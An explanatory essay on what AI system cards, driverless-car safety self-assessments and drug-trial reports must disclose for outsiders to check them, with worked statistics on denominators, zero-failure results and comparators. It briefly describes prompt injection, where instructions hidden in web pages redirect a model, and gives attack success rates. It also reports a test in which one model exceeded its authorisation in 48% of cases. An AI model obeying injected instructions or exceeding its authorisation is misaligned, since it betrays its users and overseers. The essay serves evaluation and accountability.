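# What an AI safety testing disclosure must contain for outsiders to check it

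## Three kinds of safety disclosure and what it means to check them

An AI safety testing disclosure is a developer's account of how it tested an AI system for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and what it concluded. Today it is usually a system card, which large developers publish when they release a model. The developer chooses most of the tests, runs and scores them, and writes the disclosure. Customers, regulators and outside researchers then have to work out how much of it they can verify rather than take on trust.

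Makers of driverless cars and drugs also publish accounts of their own safety testing, and drug companies have done so for decades. Two terms help compare the three fields. A narrative disclosure is a developer's own written account of how it tested a product for safety and what it concluded. A checkable claim is one published with enough detail for an outsider to recompute it, compare it with other records, rerun the test or show it false. A narrative disclosure may contain anywhere from zero to hundreds of checkable claims.

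### Driving companies

In September 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, published *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, the federal guidance on driverless cars. It covers twelve safety elements, including the operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the system is designed for), crashworthiness, cybersecurity, data recording, and the training of dealers and customers. NHTSA invites each company to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA) describing how it handles these elements. The agency cannot compel a company to write one, does not approve the result, and does not require one before the company tests or deploys cars.

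For each element, NHTSA suggests that the company acknowledge either that the element does not apply or that the "safety element was considered during product development efforts for the subject feature". A company could truthfully make the second statement whatever its tests had shown. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template*, a sample outline for the crashworthiness element, is hardly more demanding, because NHTSA asks for summaries of crash simulations, physical tests and "benchmarks for testing", but not for any results.

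This is deliberate. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A VSSA*, a justification written for federal reviewers of information requests, describes the VSSA as a "high-level summary" and leaves the format to the company. Some companies have made a safety page on their website, and others a printable booklet. NHTSA estimates that each document takes 600 hours to prepare and now expects about four new ones a year, down from an earlier estimate of twenty. In the same statement, the agency reports that states requiring a testing permit read this summary before issuing one.

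NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page lists 26 companies, with a warning that a listing is not a federal endorsement. A separate list of dead links has nine more names, including Uber and Argo AI. Tesla is on neither list. When Waymo, Google's sister company, was still the only one to have published a self-assessment, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog complained in a press release, *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*, that Waymo's document read "more like a marketing brochure than a detailed safety assessment and analysis". That is a fair description of these self-assessments in general, though NHTSA had asked Waymo for little more.

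VSSAs carry no penalties of their own, so a company that lied in one would have to answer under general law on deceptive trade practices or securities fraud. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Each report covers one event at one place and time, though companies can have parts of it redacted. Filing a false report can lead to criminal penalties. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, admitted in 2024 that it had given NHTSA a false report about a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

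Companies such as Waymo and Tesla also publish crash rates for their vehicles on their websites. These pages give figures that a VSSA can leave out, but each company decides which crashes and miles to count and which human drivers to compare its vehicles with.

### Drug trials

A drug trial usually produces three documents about the same patients. Doctors read the journal article, which is a few pages long. The investigators write it, often with staff of the company sponsoring the trial. Peer reviewers rarely see the underlying data. If the article turns out to be false, the journal can correct or retract it but cannot fine anyone.

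The registry entry is a record in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Around the time the trial begins, the sponsor states there what it will measure, and it later posts the results. US law provides civil penalties for false or missing entries. The clinical study report is the full report that the sponsor prepares for regulators. With its appendices (the protocol, the statistical plan and listings of individual patients' results), it can run to thousands of pages. A sponsor that knowingly falsifies one for the US regulator commits a crime.

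The three documents describe the same trial, so a reader can check any of them against the others. For example, the registry entry shows whether the outcome in the article's first paragraph is the one the investigators set out to measure, which a reader can't tell from the article alone. Driving companies and AI developers don't routinely leave overlapping records like these.

### AI system cards

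System cards descend from the model card, a short document that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 to accompany a trained machine learning model. System cards are now much longer, and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, 2026, runs to more than 200 pages. Both names refer to the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser ones.

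The document opens with a summary and a few pages on training, followed by about thirty pages on catastrophic risk under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In those pages, Anthropic examines whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, act against its developer's wishes in a high-stakes setting, or greatly speed up AI research. Shorter chapters then cover the model's hacking ability, its answers to harmful requests, and its conduct as an agent that writes code or operates a computer. The alignment chapter, on whether the model deceives people or oversteps its instructions, is the longest at nearly fifty pages. The last two chapters cover the model's welfare and its general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house and brought in outside testers for some.

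OpenAI groups similar topics differently. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on health, hallucinations and monitorability, which is roughly how well an overseer can catch misbehaviour by watching the model work. A regulator comparing the two companies would have to match up their tests herself.

Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act among the laws it has to satisfy. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. But much of a system card has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A false figure on political bias, for example, would mostly fall under the same general laws that cover a VSSA.

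### Four ways to check a claim

An outsider can recompute the figure in a published safety claim, compare it with an independent record, rerun the test, or name a result that would show the claim false. These tasks require quite different materials.

Recomputing a result requires the raw counts and the formula, which some passages of Anthropic's card provide. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working exploits and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic accounts for each: one was a permitted repair, six sessions yielded no working exploit, and four yielded one only with help from a weaker model. These add up to 11, and a reader who thinks some of the last four should count against Fable can redo the sum.

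The main figure on harmful requests is harder to check. Anthropic tested prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and reports the share of answers that did not facilitate the harm. Through the API, the interface for programmers, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% (± 0.73) and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34% (± 0.16). Neither score comes with the number of prompts. If the margins were ordinary 95% intervals over independent prompts, they would imply about 3,600 prompts for Fable and 53,000 for Opus, even though the test is supposed to be the same. Anthropic may have run the older model many more times or calculated the margins some other way, but a reader cannot tell.

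To check a disclosure by comparison, outsiders need a record detailed enough to match the entries, and it must be one that someone else keeps or that the company made earlier and can't alter unnoticed. For a trial, that can be the registry. For a robotaxi fleet, it can be the SGO reports, though the company writes those too, so they help mainly because lying in them is legally risky.

AI has few such records, and the nearest thing is an outside evaluation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to see how far the model might speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR worked unpaid, ran five tasks, and had access over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of this work before METR signed off on it. METR states that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In the summary of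 its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic concludes that the model falls well short of replacing its researchers, and adds that "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination". Both statements can be true, but a reader who sees only Anthropic's will probably imagine a more thorough check than METR describes.

AI safety tests should be comparatively easy to rerun, since nobody has to recruit patients or drive a million miles. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to a leading machine learning conference, lists what outsiders would need to reproduce a claim such as "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts": the prompts, the judging protocol, the scoring rubric and the exact version of the model. According to the paper, developers typically withhold the prompts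 and leave out the instructions to raters.

Even someone with all four items could get different results. Anthropic ran its harmful-request tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so a paying customer who sent the same prompts would be testing a different setup. Small changes in the test software also matter. Anthropic recently updated its version of a virology exam with images. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but on the new one Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. Anthropic does not consider these shifts meaningful for risk, and it may well be right, but a researcher who reran the exam with the wrong version would rank the two models in the wrong order.

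Naming a result that would refute the claim is the easiest of the four because it requires no secret material. The developer only has to publish a threshold before the result is known. A statement that a company "considered" crashworthiness sets no threshold, so no crash could refute it. Anthropic tested whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. It set the threshold for "low concern" at meeting all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens, by at least one method. Mythos 5.1 did so for one pathogen, and anyone can see what would have counted as failure. A clear threshold does not make a poor test reliable, though, and Anthropic doubts this test because its grader may pass designs that would not work and reject some that would.

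### From results to judgements

"Refused 94% of prompts" is a descriptive claim because it reports what happened in a test, while "safe enough to release" is a judgement, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call a normative claim. They count any claim as normative if the writers rely on it to justify a deployment decision or to argue that a threshold has been crossed or a safeguard is adequate. The 94% figure can therefore be descriptive in a results table and normative where the same report uses it to argue for release.

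The refusal rate alone is not enough to decide whether to release the model. A rate of 94% means that about six in a hundred harmful requests got some help. Whether that is tolerable depends on what those requests were about, how many people will make them, and what other safeguards exist. Two people can agree on the figure and disagree about the release without either making a mistake that a third person could find. But if the developer had stated in writing beforehand that it would not release a model scoring below 96%, an outsider could check whether it kept to that threshold, even if she thought 96% was far too low.

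Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's drop from Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse these requests and then offer practical detail meant to reduce harm, and the grading was deliberately strict. On claude.ai, the consumer site, where Anthropic adds its own safety instructions, the rate was 99.53%. This explanation is sensible, but Anthropic does not say what rate would have led it to hold the model back.

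The gap between a figure and the judgement drawn from it is wider in marketing. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI calls Astra "our most aligned model" and cites, as one piece of evidence, a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond what it was authorised to do. Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. That is a large difference on one kind of misbehaviour, but to check the claim "most aligned", a reader would also need to know which tests count and how OpenAI weighs them against each other.

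The same problem arises with biological risk, where more is at stake. Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Biologists who probed Mythos 5.1 gave it a median of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4 for the help it provided, and none gave it a 4. Anthropic lists the model's weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgement, and concludes that "in our estimation" they keep it below the threshold. By November its successor, Mythos 5.2, had better results. Graders estimated that the work teams did with it would have taken 15 working days without the model, against 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Anthropic again placed the model below CB-2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but objected that outsiders could not tell "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

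Anthropic has been more definite about AI research. In both September cards, one reason it gives for finding that the threshold has not been crossed is that it sees no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress attributable to AI. "Sustained" and "attributable" are open to interpretation, but the factor of two is explicit. When Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 did not cross this threshold either, Mowshowitz disputed the decision, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times and possibly by as much as 3. The estimate does not prove Anthropic wrong, but it gives the two sides a number to argue about, which they lack for the biology verdict.

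A developer can also help by marking which tests inform which decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the evaluations used to assess "Critical" biological capabilities in a separate section from "Additional informational assessments". Readers can then find the evidence behind the verdict, although they still need the rule for reaching a verdict from that evidence.

How far anyone can take these checks depends on who has the raw data.

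| Field | Raw data | Who holds it | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Vehicle and sensor logs, miles driven | The company | NHTSA receives reports of crashes that fall under the SGO and can demand more in an investigation; police keep their own crash reports |
| Drug trials | Individual patients' records | The sponsor and the trial sites | The US drug regulator receives patient-level data with an application; outside researchers can request access to some trials |
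| AI models | Prompts, answers and scores | The developer | Outside testers keep the results of their own runs; the public sees what the developer or the testers choose to print |

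## How much testing lies behind a count

Anyone who wants to recompute a failure rate needs the number of failures and the denominator, which is the amount of testing or use they came from. Safety claims often leave out the denominator. In November 2026, two months after Tesla's fully autonomous Cybercab went into service, Loynds (2026) reported eight crashes in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Those eight crashes would amount to about one every 15,000 miles if Tesla had 20 Cybercabs on the road, each driving 100 miles a day, but about one every 1.5 million miles if it had 2,000.

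Comparing companies by their crash counts is even riskier. In autumn 2025 Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, found 1,267 crashes involving Waymo vehicles in NHTSA's data. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, had crashed four times, but they had driven only 250,000 miles, or 62,500 miles per crash. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Waymo had driven more than 127 million miles, or about 100,000 miles per crash. Waymo's rate is rough because its crash and mileage figures may not cover quite the same driving. But Waymo may well have had the lower crash rate, even with about 300 times as many crashes.

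### Miles, patients and questions

A driving company's total mileage is only a starting point, because some miles are much harder than others. Gioino attributes 6.34 million of Waymo's 127 million miles, about 5%, to Austin. To compare the two companies' robotaxis in that city, a reader needs the Austin mileage and the Austin crashes.

Road type matters in the same way. Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver assistance system for private cars, needs a human ready to take over. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter by Brad Munchen (Motorhead, 2026), reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. If FSD had crashed once per million city miles and once per five million highway miles throughout, its overall crash rate would still have risen by about 10%, from 0.49 to 0.54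 per million miles, because more of the miles were in the city. A company could also lower its overall rate by adding highway miles. Separate miles and crashes for each road type would let readers see whether the system's safety or the mix of roads had changed.

In a drug trial, the denominator is the number of patients in each group, and investigators can count them in more than one way. Suppose 100 patients start a drug, 40 drop out, and 30 of the remaining 60 recover. The recovery rate is 50% of those who finished but 30% of those who started. CONSORT (2025), the checklist of what a report of a randomised trial must contain, therefore requires the number of patients assigned to each group, the number who received the treatment, and the number included in the analysis of the main outcome. It also requires harms by group and the precision of each main result, such as a 95% confidence interval.

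For yes-or-no outcomes, CONSORT recommends reporting both the absolute and the relative effect. A drug that cuts heart attacks from 2 in 1,000 patients to 1 in 1,000 halves the risk and spares one patient in 1,000. A company that reports only the halved risk hides how rare heart attacks were without the drug.

A developer can count three things in an AI test: the items (questions or tasks), the runs (how many times the model goes through the items) and the attempts (how many tries an attacker gets at each target). These are easy to confuse, and many runs can make a small test look big.

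### What zero failures can show

Developers are naturally keen to report that a test produced no failures at all. How much that is worth depends entirely on the denominator.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

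(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 300 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a million requests would produce about 10,000 failures. If the test had one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. They used a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate, as in the formula above, gives their figure of about 275 million miles, all without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

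Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing it is below a limit. The 95% margin of error on a count of k events is roughly 1.96/√k of the count, so a 20% margin takes 96 events. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that most crash-reporting schemes capture far fewer than the hundreds of millions of miles that severe outcomes require. Even Waymo's 127 million miles would be too few, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a one in four chance of covering that distance without a death. This is a good reason for companies to also report injuries and airbag deployments, which are much more common.

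The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same for the whole distance. Driving companies keep updating their software, so an outsider has to decide how much the miles driven on an old version count as evidence about the new one. AI developers replace whole models, and a clean result on one model is only indirect evidence about its successor.

Tesla's AI chief said on a July 2026 earnings call that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and without a notable incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If the zero is right, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one notable incident per 127,000 miles. That limit is useful, but much weaker than "zero" suggests. The zero also depends on what Tesla counts as "notable", because Motorhead found three driverless Tesla crashes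 a month in NHTSA's data from May to July.

### A crash rate from estimated miles

When there have been some failures, a reader can estimate the failure rate and work out how much chance could have affected the estimate. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin are a good example because there have been few crashes and a lot of public argument about them.

By early 2026 the fleet had been in 14 crashes since its launch the previous summer. Gioino compares these with an estimated 800,000 miles, which gives one crash per 57,000 miles. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) credits the figure to Electrek. With only 14 crashes, the figure could easily have been quite different, but many people repeated it as if it were a measurement.

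If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number over a given distance follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k crashes is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. To get an exact 95% interval for λ, one looks for two values:

- the λ at which there would be a 2.5% chance of 14 or more crashes, which is 7.65
- the λ at which there would be a 2.5% chance of 14 or fewer, which is 23.49

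Dividing 800,000 miles by each of these gives one crash per 105,000 miles at the favourable end and one per 34,000 at the other. The data are therefore consistent with a true rate almost twice as good as the headline figure, or considerably worse. Even the favourable end is well short of the 229,000 miles between minor collisions that Gioino, citing Tesla, gives for human drivers, though that benchmark has its own problems.

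The interval covers only chance in the number of crashes. It treats the 800,000 miles as exact, though outsiders had to estimate them. According to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026), Electrek extrapolated the total from Tesla's earnings data, which put the fleet at roughly 700,000 paid miles through November 2025. But in January Electrek had read a chart in Tesla's earnings report as showing about 500,000 miles by November. If the lower reading was right and the fleet then added the same 100,000 miles, the 14 crashes happened in 600,000 miles, or one per 43,000 miles, with an interval from 26,000 to 78,000.

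Using paid miles may also make the crash rate look too high. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA whether or not there is a paying passenger in the car, so the 14 crashes may include some on trips without one. If the 800,000 miles leave out those trips, the true rate is lower than one crash per 57,000 miles. An outsider can list these errors and tell whether each one raises or lowers the rate, but only Tesla can correct them.

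Tesla began removing the human safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026. Motorhead counts 24 crashes of driverless cars in nearly 2 million miles through September, or one per 83,000 miles, with a 95% interval from about 56,000 to 130,000 miles. This rate is lower than the Austin rate with monitors on board, but the two intervals overlap heavily, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

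Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the available mileage figures suggest that the crash rate per mile fell. If Tesla's driverless cars had covered about 380,000 miles by the July earnings call and nearly 2 million by the end of September, they did about 80% of their driving in the last ten weeks or so. August and September account for only 15 of the 24 crashes, or about 63%, and counting all three July crashes in that period would raise the share only to 75%. Motorhead calls the increase a surge and states that robotaxi crashes grew faster than miles, which these figures contradict. The two mileage totals come from different sources and may not count the same driving, so this is far from proof that the cars got safer. Tesla could settle the question by publishing its driverless miles for each month.

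### The mileage that NHTSA does not collect

NHTSA could also settle such questions, but the SGO doesn't require companies to include in their crash reports how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. Companies have to report where a crash happened, how severe it was and whether the automated system was on.

People have asked NHTSA to collect total mileage under its Standing General Order (SGO). In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May 26 notice responding to public comments on the order, the agency calls the SGO "an early-warning mechanism" for finding safety defects and says it is not currently meant to support "apples-to-apples" scorecards of different technologies. NHTSA argues that collecting total mileage "would alter the focus and burdens of the reporting requirements", and that it can still ask a company for its mileage when it investigates.

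This position is reasonable for finding defects. One report of a robotaxi dragging a pedestrian is enough to justify an investigation, however many miles the fleet has driven. But companies and journalists also use the crash data to argue about which cars are safe, and the data are badly incomplete for that purpose. Auto Innovators, the carmakers' trade association, complained that SGO data lack "context or normalization based on the number of vehicles or miles traveled".

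Three weeks after NHTSA's notice, and after reading a Reuters investigation of Tesla's safety statistics for FSD, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal took up the issue in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They asked NHTSA to require every company under the order to disclose its vehicle miles, the number of vehicles it has deployed, crash severity, road type and operating conditions, along with the data and methods behind any public safety claim. They also quoted the agency's "early-warning" description and wrote that "NHTSA should close that gap, not accept it." Kirkham reported in *US senators ask for review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' safety data* that NHTSA said it had received the letter and was reviewing it.

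Markey had already introduced the AV Safety Data Act in January 2026. According to his office, it would require NHTSA to make companies report their mileage. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to ask for mileage reporting.

NHTSA expects 67 companies to report crashes of automated vehicles each year, and estimates the work under the whole order at 19,208 hours. If each company also spent two hours a month on a mileage figure, as long as NHTSA allows for one crash report, that would add about 1,600 hours, or 8%. A breakdown by city and road type would take more work. Mileage for driver assistance in private cars would be harder still to report, because carmakers would depend on data that customers' cars send back. The burden argument seems weak for robotaxis, though, because a company that charges by the ride presumably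 knows how far its cars have gone.

Mileage would not be enough to rank the companies. Lin and colleagues cite California, which for years had companies report both their test miles and their disengagements, when the automated system stopped driving and a human took over. Each company chose its own vehicles and routes, so its disengagement rate depended on where it tested as well as how good its system was. California's regulator warned that the reports were not meant for comparing companies. Still, anyone could use them to calculate the rates and argue about the routes, which the SGO does not allow.

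### Why 100 runs of 33 questions are not 3,300 tests

AI developers can easily count their tests because they log every prompt and answer. But many of those tests may be near-copies of each other.

Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined this test, among others. A developer that put 33 such questions to a model 100 times each would have 3,300 answers. If the answers were independent and half of them were right, the 95% margin of error on the score would be ±1.7 percentage points, which looks very precise.

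But a model that gets a question right once will probably get it right again. Imagine a large pool of possible questions. The model answers half of them correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the developer has drawn its 33 at random. Two kinds of luck now affect the score: which questions the developer happened to draw, and how the model happened to answer on each run. The variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is the sum of the two:

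0.16/33 + 0.09/3,300 ≈ 0.0049

The 0.16 is the variance between questions, and only more questions can shrink its contribution to the error. The 0.09 is the variance between repeated answers to the same question, and its contribution is already negligible after 100 runs. The standard error is about 7 points, so the true margin is ±14 points. A single run would have given ±17, so the other 99 runs narrowed the margin by three points. The 3,300 answers give about the same precision as 51 independent ones.

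Repeated runs do help measure how the model does on these 33 questions in particular, for example to compare it with an earlier model on the same test. In that case the first term drops out and the margin is about ±1 point. But someone worried about biological weapons wants to know how the model does on the questions a malicious user might ask, which won't be the same 33.

The mistake is most dangerous when the result is zero. If none of the 3,300 runs produced a harmful answer, counting each run as a trial in the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.1%. Counting each question as one trial gives a limit of about 9%, so the model might consistently help with one similar question in eleven and the developer could still have missed them all.

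STREAM is a 2025 standard for reporting AI evaluations in system cards, first written for chemical and biological benchmarks. Under it, developers should state the number of items, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result. Reed and colleagues used it to check three reports from spring 2025, all of which included a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals for the test, but OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude 4 did not.

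More recent cards still report the amount of testing inconsistently. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives margins of error for its main score on harmful requests but not the number of prompts. If Anthropic ran the same prompts more times on one model and counted every answer as independent, that model's narrower margin applies only to those prompts, not to harmful requests in general.

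Other parts of the card are clearer about how much testing was done. For example, readers can see that the DNA-screening test covered only ten pathogens and that Mythos 5.1 succeeded with one. If the ten were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 0.3% to 45%.

Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for 74 hours without producing an exploit that Anthropic counts as the model's own unaided work. By the rule of three, similar testers might still get one as often as every 25 hours. Hours are a sensible unit here because a skilled attacker changes approach along the way, so there may be no clear point where one attempt ends and the next begins.

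### How many tries the attacker gets

The number of attempts each attacker makes can matter more than the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A developer could truthfully say either that the model resists 99% of attempts or that most attackers who try 100 times will succeed at least once.

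In prompt injection, a common case, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, and hopes the model will follow them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan for one, ten and 100 attempts. The last column below shows what the one-attempt rate would imply if the attempts were independent.

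| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rates rise more slowly, probably because some attacks work within a few tries and others hardly ever do, so repeating an attack mostly repeats its result. For the same reason, 3,300 answers are not 3,300 tests. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than the last column shows. Nobody can reliably calculate the rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one, so the developer has to measure it and state how many attempts each attacker had.

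Anthropic did this in some detail in its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the card breaks down how often prompt injections succeeded by type of product, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A customer who planned to use only one of these settings could not have learned its risk from an average of the two.

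The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports much better results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the rule of three means the rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. That 2.0% is not directly comparable to the 4.7% for Opus 4.5, which is the rate after a single attempt. After ten attempts, the rate for Opus 4.5 was already 33.6%, so if the two tests were similar, the improvement was many times larger than the rough halving that 4.7% and 2.0% suggest.

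## What the result is compared with

Readers cannot tell whether a crash rate or a test score is good without a comparator, another result to compare it with. The comparator might come from human drivers, a placebo group or an earlier model. By picking a flattering one, a company can make its product look several times safer with the same crash data.

A randomised drug trial compares patients who get the new drug with a control group, who get a placebo or an existing treatment. Investigators recruit one set of patients and assign them to the two groups at random. With enough patients, the groups will be similar in age, income and severity of illness, and also in characteristics nobody measured. If one group then does better, the cause is either the drug or chance, and a confidence interval shows how much of the difference chance could explain. The CONSORT checklist also includes a table of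 each group's characteristics at the start, so readers can check for imbalances.

Sponsors can still choose a weak comparison. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, and found that 90% favoured the sponsor's own drug. Trials of the same two drugs could have opposite conclusions depending on who paid. But a reader can look up the comparison drug and its dose in the protocol, which the investigators wrote before they had any results.

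A driving company that compares its cars with road statistics has no such safeguards. Nobody assigned drivers to cars at random, so the two groups may differ in their drivers, their roads and the age of their cars. The statistics are also already public, so the company can check how its cars compare with several sets of them before choosing one.

### Airbags against tow trucks

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said that a car on FSD was ten times safer, and the chair of its board later repeated the claim. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had counted crashes in which its own cars' airbags went off, and compared them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which were too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, and the factor of ten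 fell to about three.

That calculation combined FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for highways. In November 2025 Tesla published a new safety report that left out Autopilot and separated highways from other roads, but kept the tow-truck comparison. Its headline claim was "7x fewer major collisions". If Benedetti's correction also applies to this report, the figure falls from seven to about two. Tesla has since raised its claim to nine times, according to Motorhead.

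Tesla explains how it chose among three federal databases. One covers all crashes reported to the police, about 72% of which damage only property, and another covers only fatal crashes. Tesla judged that the third, a sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, came closest in severity to its own "major collisions". Choosing by severity is reasonable, but the third database also records whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have used only the crashes in which they did. Instead, it counted every vehicle involved in the sampled crashes, apparently including those that were driven away.

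Tesla based some of the national figures partly on data from its own fleet. The federal data don't separate highways from other roads in a way that matches Tesla's categories, so Tesla took the split from its manually driven cars and assumed that it held for the whole country. Nobody measured the national rate of minor collisions, so Tesla estimated it from the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own fleet. It then used that estimate to claim that FSD has seven times fewer minor collisions than the US average.

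The cars also differ in age, averaging 4.1 years for Teslas and 12.8 for all US vehicles, according to Reuters. Most carmakers have added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring in recent years, so nearly any new car should beat the national average.

Figures in Tesla's report show how much the comparator matters. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025), a critique by a Carnegie Mellon University specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, uses three of them, which appear to be for highways. Cars on FSD went 8.9 million miles per major collision, Teslas driven manually with active safety features went 5 million, and the US average was 1.5 million.

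FSD against the US average: 8.9 / 1.5 ≈ 5.9

FSD against manually driven Teslas: 8.9 / 5 ≈ 1.8

Manually driven Teslas against the US average: 5 / 1.5 ≈ 3.3

The first ratio is the product of the other two. A Tesla with a human driving and FSD switched off already goes 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle, so most of the 5.9 does not come from FSD. For all roads in early 2026, Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives 2.2 million miles for manually driven Teslas and 660,000 for the average US vehicle, also a ratio of 3.3. Newer cars may explain some of this gap, but Benedetti's correction was also by a factor of about three, so the mismatch between counting airbag deployments and counting towed vehicles could account for nearly all of it.

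Tesla discloses much of this in its fine print. It acknowledges that the average US car is more than twelve years old, and that unreported crashes and small federal samples could raise or lower the national figure. It calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas "the most direct and statistically valid". But its executives quoted the national comparison to investors, which shows a much larger advantage for FSD than the comparison with modern Teslas driven manually.

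No regulator seems to have checked the claims. NHTSA referred Reuters to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment. In the letter published by Senator Markey's office, the two senators asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated the statistical validity of the claims of seven and ten times.

### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla has published much better evidence for European regulators. *Article 39*, an online dashboard supporting its application to offer FSD in Europe, reports major collisions and miles driven on each type of road. The figures below are for North America from January to October 2025, and all the manually driven cars have active safety features.

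| Road type | FSD: collisions | FSD: million miles | Manual: collisions | Manual: million miles | Manual rate / FSD rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 1,206 | 2,430 | 11,409 | 1.8 |
| Arterial | 29 | 201 | 1,153 | 2,511 | 3.2 |
| Urban collector | 162 | 423 | 6,275 | 8,258 | 2.0 |
| Local access | 49 | 82 | 2,810 | 2,812 | 1.7 |
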